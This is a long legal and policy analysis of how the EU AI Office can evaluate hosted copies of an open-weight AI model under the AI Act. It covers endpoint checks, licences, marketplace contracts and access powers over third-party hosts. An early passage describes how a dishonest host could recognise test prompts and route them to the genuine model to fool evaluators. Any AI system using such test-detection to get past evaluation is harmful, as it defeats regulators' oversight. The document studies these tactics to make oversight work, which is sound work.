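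A host might also treat a regulator differently from other customers. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest host could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending other requests to a cheaper one. The AI Office can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and unpublished prompts that resemble normal requests. Even then, passing a test does not prove that the host serves the right model, because the test covers only the answers the AI Office collected.

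Finding the cause usually requires the host's cooperation or legal access to its machines. An inspector could compare the checksums of the weight files with those of the published version, and read the system prompt, the filter rules and the software's launch settings. Compressing the files changes their checksums even if the host altered nothing else, so the inspector would need to repeat the compression and compare the results. The inspector should also check how the host distributes requests, because finding the correct files on one machine proves little if most requests go to another.

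Some checks don't require a visit but work only if the host cooperates, so they suit hosts that want to prove their honesty. In *DiFR* (2025), the host discloses exactly how it runs the model, including the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices). A verifier can then repeat the calculation and see whether the host's answers differ by more than normal rounding errors. Cai and colleagues also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected hardware that can certify which software it is running.

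### Is a difference evidence about the provider's model?

A difference at one host may reflect only what that host did. Azure scored low because it was running outdated software, so its score was not evidence of how OpenAI had built or released the model. The AI Office therefore needs to find the cause of a difference before using it against the provider.

The AI Office can do much of this on its own machines. If a host's endpoint helps with hacking requests that the Office's reference copy refuses, the Office can change its copy's settings one at a time and see when the refusals stop. If they stop when it leaves out the provider's recommended system prompt, that is evidence about the provider's release, because any host can omit that prompt. If no setting reproduces the difference, the host may have fine-tuned the weights, a common change that the provider's risk assessment should have covered.

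The AI Office should compare a host's copy with the published weights, run according to the provider's published instructions, rather than with the provider's API. Moonshot's API, for example, corrects certain formatting errors before they reach the model and prevents the model from calling tools that the customer has not offered. The published files did not include those protections, so a host that ran the files exactly as released would have performed worse than the API. If the reference copy has the same problem as the host's, the provider cannot blame the host. The faulty Kimi K2 template was partly such a case, because Moonshot had published it with the weights.

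Tools added by a host need similar treatment. Suppose the reference copy solves 25 per cent of the hacking tasks, and a hosted copy with tools for running programs and searching the web solves 40 per cent. The host made the system more dangerous by adding the tools, but only because the model was able to use them. The AI Office can give its own copy the same tools. If that copy also solves about 40 per cent, the Office can reasonably ask why the provider did not test the model with common tools in its risk assessment.

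Providers have an interest in blaming hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* distinguishes "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations" and attributes many of the complaints about the company's models to users' incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot also publishes tests that a host can run to check its set-up, which take about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. OpenAI offers a quicker check for gpt-oss. Kundel's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (2025) says that a host that scores over 90 per cent on the tool-calling tests with no invalid requests has probably set the model up correctly, though the check does not guarantee full accuracy.

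The AI Office could ask the example provider for any such tests and run them at the endpoints it has flagged. If an endpoint fails, the host's set-up is the more likely explanation. If it passes but still behaves more dangerously than the reference, the provider's explanation becomes less convincing, although the host may have changed something the tests do not cover. In either case, a finding against the provider should be based on behaviour that the AI Office has reproduced with the published weights, because the provider can check that result itself but has no access to the host's machines.

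## Deciding whose hosting infrastructure the decision covers

Finding out why a hosted copy behaves differently usually requires access to the machines it runs on. Article 2(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to request "access to the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model" in an access decision, but does not specify whose infrastructure.

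The omission rarely matters for a closed model. For the open-weight example model, the clause could cover only the servers behind the provider's API, or it could also cover the cloud marketplaces, the 400 independent endpoints and every private copy.

The "hosting" clause more naturally refers to machines that run the model, because the same list includes inspecting the system state "during interaction with the model". Since "hosting" could also include repositories that only store the files, the decision should specify that it means machines that run the model.

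### BSA's objection

In its April 2026 comments on the draft, BSA pointed out that providers routinely distribute models through cloud platforms, repositories and API services that other companies operate. A provider may have no contractual or legal authority to give the Commission access to those companies' machines. An open-weight model may have thousands of deployments across the EU after its provider has stopped hosting it.

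BSA argued that Article 92(3) of the Act covers access to the model, not to third parties' infrastructure. It asked the Commission to limit the clause to infrastructure "owned or controlled by the provider" and to create a separate mechanism for approaching hosts directly.

The Commission did neither. The final text keeps the draft's phrase, which PPC Land reported in March, and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The Commission does not explain why in the recitals. It may have wanted the wider meaning, or it may have thought the limit too obvious to state. It may also have left the question to individual decisions, which under Article 2(1) must specify the components and conditions of access. This last possibility would fit the first recital, which gives legal certainty as a reason for requiring these details.

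BSA's members include Microsoft, Cloudflare and Databricks, which run other developers' models for their customers, so its proposal would protect hosts as well as providers. But BSA accurately describes how open-weight models spread.

Supporters of deep access have said little about independent hosts. Uuk welcomed the mention of hosting infrastructure, partly because a detailed list would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. Access to the provider's own machines would largely meet his concern about the limits of API tests.

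### Three readings of the clause

The clause has at least three possible meanings:

- **Ownership:** it covers only machines that the provider owns.
- **Control:** it also covers machines that the provider can open to the Commission through a contract or its practical control over them.
- **Any copy:** it covers every machine that runs the model, whoever operates it.

BSA's phrase "owned or controlled" is close to the control reading, but it leaves open what counts as control. BSA objected that providers may lack the authority to grant access, but this objection doesn't apply where a contract gives the provider that authority.

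A provider that can log in to a host's infrastructure does not necessarily control it. Suppose a hospital runs the example model and pays the provider to maintain it. The provider's engineers may have a password that they are allowed to use only to repair faults. They could technically let an inspector in, but would probably breach the contract and might expose patients' data. Conversely, a provider may have no password but have a contractual right to audit a company that serves its model. The AI Office should therefore ask whether the provider can lawfully give access or require the operator to give it.

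### Testing the readings against the wording

EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the same methods to the Code. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should interpret a rule so that it has practical effect.

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" through APIs or other appropriate technical means, which can include access to a server. This wording does not by itself exclude independent hosts, because an unaltered copy on a Spanish bank's server, for example, is still a copy of the model concerned.

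Article 92(5) is more restrictive. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider or its representative must supply the information requested. If the provider is a company, the people legally authorised to represent it must give access on its behalf. The bank's managers do not represent the provider, so Article 92 places no duty on them. Even if the power is read to cover any copy of the model, it would at most require the provider to obtain access from the bank.

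The rest of the Act also suggests that the legislature did not intend this. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the July amendments, lists deployers separately from providers of general-purpose models, so the legislature could have named deployers in Article 92 but did not. Article 92 also contains nothing similar to Articles 67 and 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which let the Commission request information from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement and inspect their premises.

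The Implementing Regulation also allows access that includes, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of the ...". If the provider's engineers administer a rented server, the Commission can request the same rights there, even though another company owns the machine. This supports the reading based on control rather than ownership. The words "not limited to" allow deeper access than employees have, but they do not clearly extend it to machines that no employee can access. The European Commission's January workshop on embedded evaluations also concerns the provider's own models and systems, but this is weak evidence of what Article 2 means.

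The provider must also keep access free of constraints that impede the evaluation, and a contract can be such a constraint. If the example provider's cloud contract forbids it to share its administrator account, it should ask the cloud company for an exception or set up an equivalent copy elsewhere. The duty applies to "the access provided", and the provider has no access to an independent host's machines. This weakens any argument that the host's refusal is also a constraint the provider must overcome.

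Under the ownership reading, a provider could avoid the clause by renting all its servers, as many do, and claiming that it had no hosting infrastructure. The Commission is unlikely to have intended that result.

### The case for covering every copy

The any-copy reading has some support in the text. The clause on employee access refers to employees "of the provider", while the clause on infrastructure has no such limit. The Commission did not add one after BSA warned it about independent hosts.

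A better argument is based on the purpose of an evaluation. Under Article 92(1)(b), the AI Office may investigate systemic risks at EU level, and these depend on how people run a model. If most users reach the example model through independent hosts, inspecting the provider's servers covers only a small part of its use. The provider chose to release the weights, and it benefits from their spread, so it should not be able to avoid scrutiny by letting others host the model.

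The principle of *effet utile*, under which EU law is interpreted so that it achieves its purpose, strengthens this argument. CVCE's *VII. The legality of acts* cites a 1956 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that the High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had some independence in deciding which implementing measures it needed to achieve the treaty's objectives. The Commission could similarly argue that it needs access to hosted copies to investigate the risks of open-weight models effectively.

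But the AI Office can already investigate much of this through its own tests and ordinary customer accounts. Neither method finds privately altered copies, but a demand addressed to the provider wouldn't find them either, because the provider usually doesn't know where they are.

Even the known endpoints would be a problem. Suppose that the provider asked all 400 hosts for access and that each had an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing:

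0.99^400 = 0.018

Even if each host were 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them would agree is less than 2 per cent. In practice, far fewer would probably agree, since inspectors might see their trade secrets and customers' data. A provider that did everything it could would still almost certainly fail to comply with a decision covering every endpoint.

Such a decision would also be hard to justify as proportionate. The compliance ground in Article 92(1)(a) concerns what the provider did, and an independent host's server provides little evidence of that. The systemic-risk ground gives more reason to examine hosted copies, but the AI Office would have to explain why testing a sample of them through customer accounts was not enough. Access to a hospital's machines could expose medical records unrelated to whether the model helps hackers.

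### Limits on what an implementing act can add

The Implementing Regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the AI Act does not contain. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. Supplementing or amending a law's non-essential elements requires a delegated act under Article 290, and the legislature must expressly delegate that power. Article 92(6) of the Act provides only for implementing acts.

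In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an implementing measure must comply with the essential general aims of the law it implements, be necessary or appropriate for applying that law, and not supplement or amend it, even in non-essential respects. The case concerned EURES, a network of employment services that the Commission had opened to private agencies. The European Parliament objected that the parent regulation mentioned only public services. The Court upheld the Commission's decision because nothing in that regulation reserved cooperation between employment services for public bodies.

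The Commission could make a similar argument about Article 92(3), which does not limit access to the provider's own machines. One weakness in the comparison is that private agencies could choose whether to become EURES partners, and had to accept its conditions if they did. Under the any-copy reading, either hosts would have to open their machines against their will or the provider would have to guarantee access it could not deliver. Either would be a new obligation, and Article 92(5) already specifies who must give access.

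A VAT case supports the control reading better. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online platforms and VAT collection* (2023), the British authorities treated Fenix, which operates OnlyFans, as the supplier of the content that creators sold there. They relied on an implementing regulation under which a platform counts as the supplier if it authorises the charge to the customer, authorises delivery or sets the general terms. The Court held that the regulation merely clarified the VAT Directive, because a platform with any of these powers can unilaterally define essential elements of the supply.

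An implementing act can therefore identify the responsible party by following economic and commercial reality. VAT law uses different concepts from the AI Act, but its criteria are still useful. An independent inference company sets its own prices and terms, chooses its customers and can stop the service. The example provider does none of these things at that company's endpoints, but it does all of them on its own API, including the part that runs on rented servers.

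The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul an implementing measure that goes too far. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it annulled rules for operations by the EU border agency, Frontex, that included powers to stop and search ships at sea. *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* (den Heijer and Tauschinsky, 2013) notes that the case concerned fundamental rights as well as the division of powers between institutions. Entering a company's server is far less intrusive than intercepting migrants, but EU law also protects business premises and trade secrets, so an obligation to open them should come from the legislature.

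In 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decisions that set supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission had put its method for counting users in implementing decisions, but the Digital Services Act required a delegated act. The companies still owed the fees, and the court kept the decisions in effect for a limited time so that the Commission could correct the error. A court might be less lenient if it annulled an access decision for exceeding the AI Act, because the error would concern whether the obligation existed.

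Lawyers for the institutions and for industry have described the limits in similar ways. In 2011, the legal service of the Council of the European Union advised that a law's scope and the general nature of its obligations are essential elements, which the legislature should define. The Council is part of the legislature, so it has an interest in limiting the Commission's powers. In 2026, CCIA Europe objected to the Commission's power to order interim measures on the ground that an implementing regulation cannot exceed the powers in the law it implements. The same principle applies here.

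A court would probably interpret the infrastructure clause narrowly and leave it in force, because EU courts read implementing acts consistently with their parent laws where the wording allows. The time limit for directly challenging the Implementing Regulation expired in mid-October 2026, but a provider that challenges an access decision in court can still argue under Article 277 TFEU that the underlying clause is invalid.

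The control reading fits the Act best. It covers the rented servers that the ownership reading would miss, without making providers responsible for machines run by independent hosts. No court has ruled on the question, so the AI Office should not use its first access decision to test a wider reading.

### What licences and marketplace contracts allow

Whether the example provider controls a hosted copy depends partly on the licence. Suppose the provider released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell them, provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. The licence gives the provider no right to inspect a user's machines or learn who the users are. A host may have received the files from someone else and never dealt with the provider.

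The Apache 2.0 licence, another common choice, is no more useful for this purpose. Its conditions, such as keeping notices and marking changed files, apply when someone redistributes the material. A company that sells answers through an API without passing on the weights does not normally trigger them.

Some developers add commercial conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. This helps the public identify large hosts but does not give the provider or a regulator access to their servers.

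Marketplace contracts can give a provider more influence, though not necessarily access. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region where it operates. AWS staff run these accounts, and the model providers cannot access them. If one of the example model's two marketplaces works this way, the provider cannot give the AI Office access to the deployment account by sharing a login.

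Providers can still negotiate how a marketplace runs their models. AWS's *Data retention* reports that some providers require human review of customers' inputs and outputs as a condition of offering their models. AWS carries out the review and does not show the content to the provider. A provider could similarly negotiate a right to have the marketplace run tests or confirm its settings. The provider would have less bargaining power with an MIT-licensed model, because the marketplace can download the weights without the provider's agreement.

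Other marketplace products run under a contract between the seller and the buyer. The 2023 version of the AWS standard contract bans buyers from giving third parties "access of any kind" to licensed materials. A buyer that wanted to help the AI Office voluntarily might therefore worry about breaching its contract with the provider. The provider could remove that worry with a written waiver, which an access decision could reasonably request. The contract's terms apply to open-source components only as far as their own licences allow, so a buyer with MIT-licensed weights may not need a waiver.

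The standard contract also lets a buyer who is charged by usage ask the seller for documents that verify the bill, but this right does not help a seller who wants to inspect the buyer's server. AWS explains that sellers and buyers can also negotiate custom terms in private offers, so the AI Office should not rely on the standard contract. Before it drafts the decision, it should use Article 91 to ask the example provider for its actual marketplace contracts.

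Knowing which cloud company hosts a copy of a model is not enough to tell who controls it. AWS lists several ways to run DeepSeek's R1 models, from a ready-made marketplace version to rented servers where customers install a smaller version themselves. The controls AWS suggests for restricting DeepSeek models within an organisation do not work on those rented servers. A decision covering "all copies on AWS" would include copies run by Amazon, the provider and thousands of unrelated customers.

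### Applying the control reading to the example model

The example provider runs its API partly in its own data centre and partly on rented servers. The table compares these two locations with four others where the model's files may be. "Holding the keys" means having the administrator accounts and passwords that control a machine.

| Place | Who holds the keys | Which readings cover it | What the provider can deliver | What a sound decision would ask |
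|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | The provider | All three | Full access | Settings, serving software, filters and a separate test copy |
| Rented cloud | The provider, for its account; the cloud company, for the building and hardware | Control and any copy | Access through its account | The same as in its own data centre, without entry to the building |
| Cloud marketplace | Usually the cloud company | Any copy; control if the provider has a right to grant access | Its contract, any access rights it has and a waiver of its own restrictions | Use of existing rights; otherwise a request to the cloud company and a copy of the reply |
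| File repository | The operator; the provider, for its own account | None, if hosting means running the model | Unpublished files, version history and download counts | These items under a separate heading |
| Independent inference company | The company, sometimes with its cloud supplier | Any copy | Information about the company and any contract with it | No access to the company's machines |
| Hospital server | The hospital | Any copy | Usually nothing; perhaps a maintenance contract | No access to the hospital's machines |

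A contract can change which row applies to a copy. If an inference company runs the official API on the provider's behalf, it isn't an independent host, and the provider should use its contractual rights to arrange access. The AI Office should also check who owns the hosting company, so that a provider can't exclude its servers from the decision by transferring them to a subsidiary it controls.

The AI Office may not need access to all of the infrastructure, even where the provider can grant it. Evaluators testing whether a filter blocks hacking requests might need only the filter's code, its settings and a test copy. Full administrator access to a live server could expose customers' conversations and let an evaluator interrupt the service by mistake. The decision should therefore specify what evaluators may read, run and change on each group of machines.

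### Could future licences require access?

A provider could write a new licence that requires commercial hosts to admit the Commission's evaluators. If every host accepted it, the provider would have a contractual right to arrange access, and the control reading would cover many more machines.

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, but not set the terms of its licence. Article 93 might be a better basis for requiring a licence term, since it lets the Commission request measures to reduce risk after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A provider could also offer the term as a commitment. The Commission would still have to show that the term was proportionate and would reduce the risk, which is difficult when the most dangerous users are the least likely to obey a licence.

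The new term would normally apply only to future releases. People who already have the example model under the MIT licence could keep using and sharing it under that licence. Enforcement would also be uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the provider might have to rely on a contract, which would not easily bind someone who received the files from a third party and never accepted the terms.

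An access term could also disqualify the model as open source. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the most widely used, requires that people can use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. A duty to admit inspectors would burden people's use of the model, even though it would not forbid any purpose. If the duty applied only to commercial hosts, it might also breach the Initiative's rule against discriminating between fields of use.

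An open-source licence can place duties on people who run a service. The GNU Affero General Public License, which the Open Source Initiative has approved, requires anyone who modifies the software and lets others use it over a network to offer those users the source code. But that duty gives users the same freedoms that the operator received, whereas a term requiring evaluation access would give an authority power over the operator's machines. Many developers would probably not accept a licence with such a term as open source.

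The Commission's guidelines on the Act's open-source test do not mention a duty to admit inspectors. The Commission would be in an awkward position if it demanded such a duty and then treated it as a reason to withdraw the open-source exemptions. The example provider does not currently have those exemptions, so withdrawing them would instead affect providers of smaller models, whose hosts the Commission has the least reason to inspect.

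A partner programme would avoid most of these problems. The provider could keep the MIT licence and let hosts advertise themselves as official partners only if they agreed to disclose their settings and give evaluators access. Reputable hosts might join to attract customers. Hosts that had removed the safeguards would probably not join, so the programme would mainly help the AI Office examine ordinary commercial copies.

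### Wording for the decision

The access decision should define hosting infrastructure itself and not copy the Implementing Regulation's phrase. It should list the provider's known deployments in an annex and fix the date on which the provider's access rights count, so that the provider cannot cancel a useful contract after receiving the decision. The definition should include altered copies, such as compressed ones. For the example model, the clause could read:

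1. In this decision, "hosting infrastructure" means machines and serving software that run the model version in Annex I, or an altered copy of it, and to which the provider can lawfully give the Commission access, or require another person to give it, on the date of notification. Storing the model's files is not hosting.

2. Annex II lists the hosting infrastructure known to the Commission. The provider shall report any errors or omissions within five working days.

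3. For each deployment in Annex II, the provider shall give the Commission access to the settings, serving software and filters, and to a separate copy of the model that serves no customers. The provider shall not include the content of customers' requests.

4. If a contract restricts this access, the provider shall ask the other party for consent within two working days and send the Commission the relevant terms, its request and any reply. If the other party does not consent, the provider shall supply a test copy on other machines with the same weights, software and settings, as far as it knows them and may lawfully use them.

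5. This decision does not require the provider to give access to machines that another person operates independently and that the provider has no right to open. It places no obligation on that person.

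## Legal routes to an independent host

The access decision drafted for the example model leaves out independent hosts' machines because Article 92 places no duty on those hosts. Article 91 doesn't either. It lets the Commission request information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", as reproduced by Springlex, and requests on behalf of the scientific panel also go to providers. If a Dutch inference company refuses to tell the AI Office how it has altered the example model, it breaches neither article.

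The AI Office has other ways to learn about a host's copy, some of which go through national authorities. The easiest ways require no legal power over the host, but they depend most on what the host chooses to sell or show.

### Buying ordinary access

The AI Office, like anyone else, can open an account with a commercial host. It can justify the purchase as part of its task of monitoring model providers, which the Future of Life Institute traces to Article 89(1) of the Act. An account gives the AI Office enough answers for the endpoint checks described earlier, but does not let it inspect the machines. Hosts do not sell access to private copies.

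The host's terms of service may forbid automated testing or requests for attack code, and the host may close an account that breaks them. National market surveillance authorities have a stronger position because the European Union's general law on checking products, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lets them buy samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them (Article 14(4)).

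Article 92 does not give the AI Office the power to use false names when it evaluates models, so a host could argue that the legislature did not want it to. The Office can largely avoid this argument by having a contractor open the account in the contractor's own name. The contractor would not have to lie about who it is, though it would not disclose its client.

### Voluntary cooperation

A host may agree to show the AI Office its weight files, settings and filters, perhaps to clear itself of suspicion. This needs no special legal basis and could reveal as much as an inspection.

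Under Article 9(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings against a provider agrees that the Commission may give access to those documents under the rules on the case file. This gives hosts a reason to hesitate before volunteering documents, because the provider may well be a competitor selling access to the same model.

Article 8 reduces the risk because the provider cannot see the file before it receives preliminary findings, and only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from these advisers too. The AI Office should explain these rules before it asks a host for help, because a host that discovers them later is unlikely to help again.

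The AI Office also has little protection against a false answer from a host. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for supplying misleading information, but not a host that is not a provider. The Office should therefore check what a host tells it, for example by comparing the disclosed settings with the endpoint's behaviour. It should also ask for a separate test copy, since a host may have no lawful ground for handing over its customers' personal data.

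### Treating the host as a provider

A host that passes the one-third test is the provider of its modified model. The Commission can then use Articles 91 and 92 against the host directly, and the access decision can cover the machines the host controls. This route gives the AI Office more access than any other, but very few hosts qualify.

Proving that a host qualifies as a provider is also difficult. The AI Office needs to know how much compute the host used, but Article 91 obliges only a provider to answer. The Office would have to start from other evidence, such as a technical report or an announcement about rented chips, and address its request to the host as a suspected provider. The host could refuse and argue in court that it never had a duty to reply. A host that used little compute would often do better to send its figures, because they would normally settle the question.

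### Market surveillance of AI systems

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid model, and national market surveillance authorities carry out the member states' part of it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the product-checking law applies to AI systems as if they were products, and every operator listed in Article 2(1) of the Act, including providers and deployers of AI systems, counts as an economic operator.

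These authorities have the powers over hosts that the AI Office lacks. They can demand technical documents and data wherever the operator stores them, ask who supplies whom, inspect without notice and enter business premises. Some member states may require a court's approval first. The authorities can also order an operator to correct a fault, and can restrict or withdraw a system if the operator does not.

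An authority can use these powers on an independent host only if it shows that the host is an operator. A company with its own chat website normally qualifies, as does a bank whose staff use the model, but a company that sells only API access to the bare model may not.

Article 25(4) of the Act offers a way around this problem. It requires a company that supplies a model or service for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Under the product-checking law, anyone with legal obligations relating to the manufacture of a product is an economic operator. A national authority could therefore argue that an inference company supplying the example model for a high-risk system is an economic operator, even if it sells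 only API access. The argument is reasonable, but no court has considered it.

It also cannot be used yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The recitals give as one reason for the delay that national authorities were set up late, so some member states may have had nobody to enforce the rules.

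Until then, authorities can enforce the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules. From 2 December 2026, they could use one of the prohibitions to investigate a host whose website makes intimate images of real people without their consent. But no rule now in force for AI systems prohibits an ordinary chatbot from explaining how to break into a network, which is the AI Office's concern about the example model.

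### Article 75 after the Digital Omnibus

Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or companies in the same group developed both the system and the model
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

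National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise belong to the first group, including those related to regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. They also supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

For its own two groups, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and some others. Under the new Article 75a, it can order operators "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. The AI Office can therefore enter the example provider's European offices to inspect its chatbot, although Article 92 does not let it enter them to evaluate the model inside.

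Most independent hosts are outside the first group because they build on another company's model. The exception is a host that has modified the model enough to become its provider and has also built a system on it.

| Independent host | Who supervises its AI system | Can that authority inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to the bare model | Possibly nobody | Only if the API counts as an AI system or the host counts as an operator for another reason |
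| Runs a chat website on the model | National authority | Yes, to enforce the rules now in force |
| Has become the provider of a modified model and built a chatbot on it | AI Office | Yes, under Article 75a |
| Uses the model inside a bank | National authority, in some cases the financial supervisor | Yes, but few rules apply to it before December 2027 |
| Has built the model into its own very large online platform | AI Office | Yes, under Article 75a |
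| Runs the model at home for personal use | Nobody | No |

The AI Office might try to use national authorities to inspect other hosts. The new Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to give the Office "the necessary assistance for the exercise of its powers", including in inspections, and does not expressly limit this to its powers over AI systems. The Office could argue that a national authority must therefore help with a model evaluation under Article 92. This reading is weak because Article 75 concerns the supervision of AI systems. It would also fail for a host that sells only the bare model, since national authorities can inspect only operators.

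#### What Article 75(3) does

Article 75(3) helps national authorities get information from the AI Office, but it does not give the Office a way to get information from hosts. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, if necessary after using its powers against the model's provider.

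Article 75(3) gives the AI Office no power over the host. If the missing information concerns the host's own changes to the model, the provider will not have it, and the Office cannot compel the host to supply it. The provision is therefore most useful for questions about the original model, such as how its provider tested it.

The provision probably cannot help anyone yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect at the same time as the other postponed rules. Meanwhile, Article 88(2), quoted in RGPD's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers if the request is necessary and proportionate for the authority's tasks under the Act.

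### When the host is a regulated platform

The second group in Article 75 gives the AI Office its clearest power over an independent host. Suppose a shopping platform has 60 million monthly users in the EU, above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, and the Commission has designated it. The platform runs an altered copy of the example model in its customer assistant. As the assistant's provider, the platform must give the AI Office access to the assistant if ordered, even though it did not develop the original model.

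The AI Office's power to demand access has limits. If the platform buys the assistant from another company, the Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the platform as a deployer. If the platform builds the assistant but rents the model from an inference company, the Office can demand access to the assistant but may have no power over the inference company's machines.

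The Office must also use Article 75a for the purpose of supervising AI systems, so the platform could challenge an inspection whose real purpose was to evaluate the provider's model. If the inspection had a genuine supervisory purpose, such as checking whether the assistant tells users they are talking to a machine, the AI Office would have a good case for using relevant evidence in the model evaluation too. Article 75a(8) restricts the use of this information to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models.

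The Digital Services Act provides investigative powers, but they are for enforcing the Act itself. A model repository is a hosting service under the Act because it stores files for its users, and it is often also an online platform because it shows those files to the public. An inference company has a weaker connection to the Act because it mainly generates answers and does not store content for its customers.

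National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller services. They can demand information about a suspected infringement from a service and from other businesses that may know about it, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. The infringement must be of the Digital Services Act, such as a repository ignoring reports of illegal content. The example model's ability to help hackers is not in itself such an infringement.

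The AI Office cannot freely use findings from a Digital Services Act investigation to enforce the AI Act. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, authorities should use information obtained under either law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### How other EU laws treat third parties

The Commission has broader powers in competition and platform cases. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases, lets it require undertakings (anyone engaged in economic activity) to provide "all necessary information", according to Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*. A paper published by the OECD explains that the Commission can ask any undertaking that might hold relevant information, whether or not it was involved in the conduct under investigation.

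The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies, follows this model and adds technical material. Article 21 lets the Commission demand undertakings' data, algorithms and information about testing (Prighter, *Chapter 5*). Recital 82 says the Commission should also be able to request information from any natural or legal person (Prighter, *Recital 82*). The Digital Services Act is narrower. Under Article 67, the Commission can request information from people other than the platform only if they are acting in the course of business and are likely to know about the suspected infringement (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*).

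| Law | Operative words | Who must answer | Whose premises the Commission can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003 | "all necessary information" | Any undertaking | Any undertaking's |
| Digital Markets Act | "any data and algorithms of undertakings" | Any undertaking | Any undertaking's |
| Digital Services Act | "any other natural or legal person" | The platform and businesses that may know about the suspected infringement | The same businesses' |
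| AI Act, models | "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" | The model's provider | Nobody's |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | "order operators to provide access" | Operators of those systems | Those operators', in the EU |

The AI Act's rules on models have no equivalent of competition law's "undertakings" or the Digital Services Act's "any other person". Adding the Digital Services Act's wording would help only partly, because it depends on a suspected infringement. The AI Office could question hosts when it suspected the example provider of breaking the AI Act, but perhaps not when it was investigating systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b), which requires no such suspicion. Competition law's wording would cover both situations.

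Even that would not give evaluators everything they need. A host could answer an information request with documents without letting anyone run a test on its machines. Inspectors can examine the machines, but an inspection usually lasts days, and the full test plan for the example model takes about two weeks on one server.

### BSA's proposal for a direct mechanism

BSA requested a separate mechanism that would allow the Commission "to engage directly with the hosting provider" when an evaluation needs a host's machines. Who could create this mechanism depends on whether hosts would have to cooperate, which BSA did not explain.

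The Commission could set up a voluntary version. Article 92(6) requires it to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations, which could include a standard confidentiality agreement, a list of settings to disclose and a contact point for hosts. It could start by publishing a template and inviting hosts to use it, without changing the Implementing Regulation.

A compulsory version would need an amendment to the Act, because an implementing act cannot place new duties on hosts. The Omnibus supports this view. Parliament and the Council put the AI Office's powers to question and inspect operators of AI systems in the Act itself, and recital 33 refers to "essential elements" of those powers, which only the legislature can decide.

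An amendment is possible but would take time. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, according to Lawfare, and Parliament and the Council adopted it the following July, under pressure from an approaching deadline. Member states were also somewhat cautious about the AI Office's powers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that they replaced a duty to open an investigation on reasonable suspicion with an option to do so. They might be even more cautious about a power over companies that neither made the model nor broke any rule.

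#### Which hosts it should cover

The case for a mechanism to reach independent hosts is strongest for companies that run a systemic-risk model as a service for others. They serve many users, can usually produce a test copy, and can be found by the AI Office. A mechanism for every host would also cover hospitals, universities and hobbyists, most of whom know nothing useful about the provider's compliance.

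A size threshold would protect small companies but would exempt a small host that had deliberately removed the model's safeguards. The law could therefore cover large hosts generally, and smaller ones only if the AI Office had specific evidence, such as a failed endpoint check. An amendment could read:

> The Commission may require any person who runs a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk as a service for others to supply information necessary for an evaluation under Article 92(1). If that information is insufficient, the Commission may by decision require that person to provide a separate copy of the model, as served to customers, for testing. Persons below the size threshold in Annex [X] shall have these duties only if the Commission has specific evidence that their copy differs materially from the published model.

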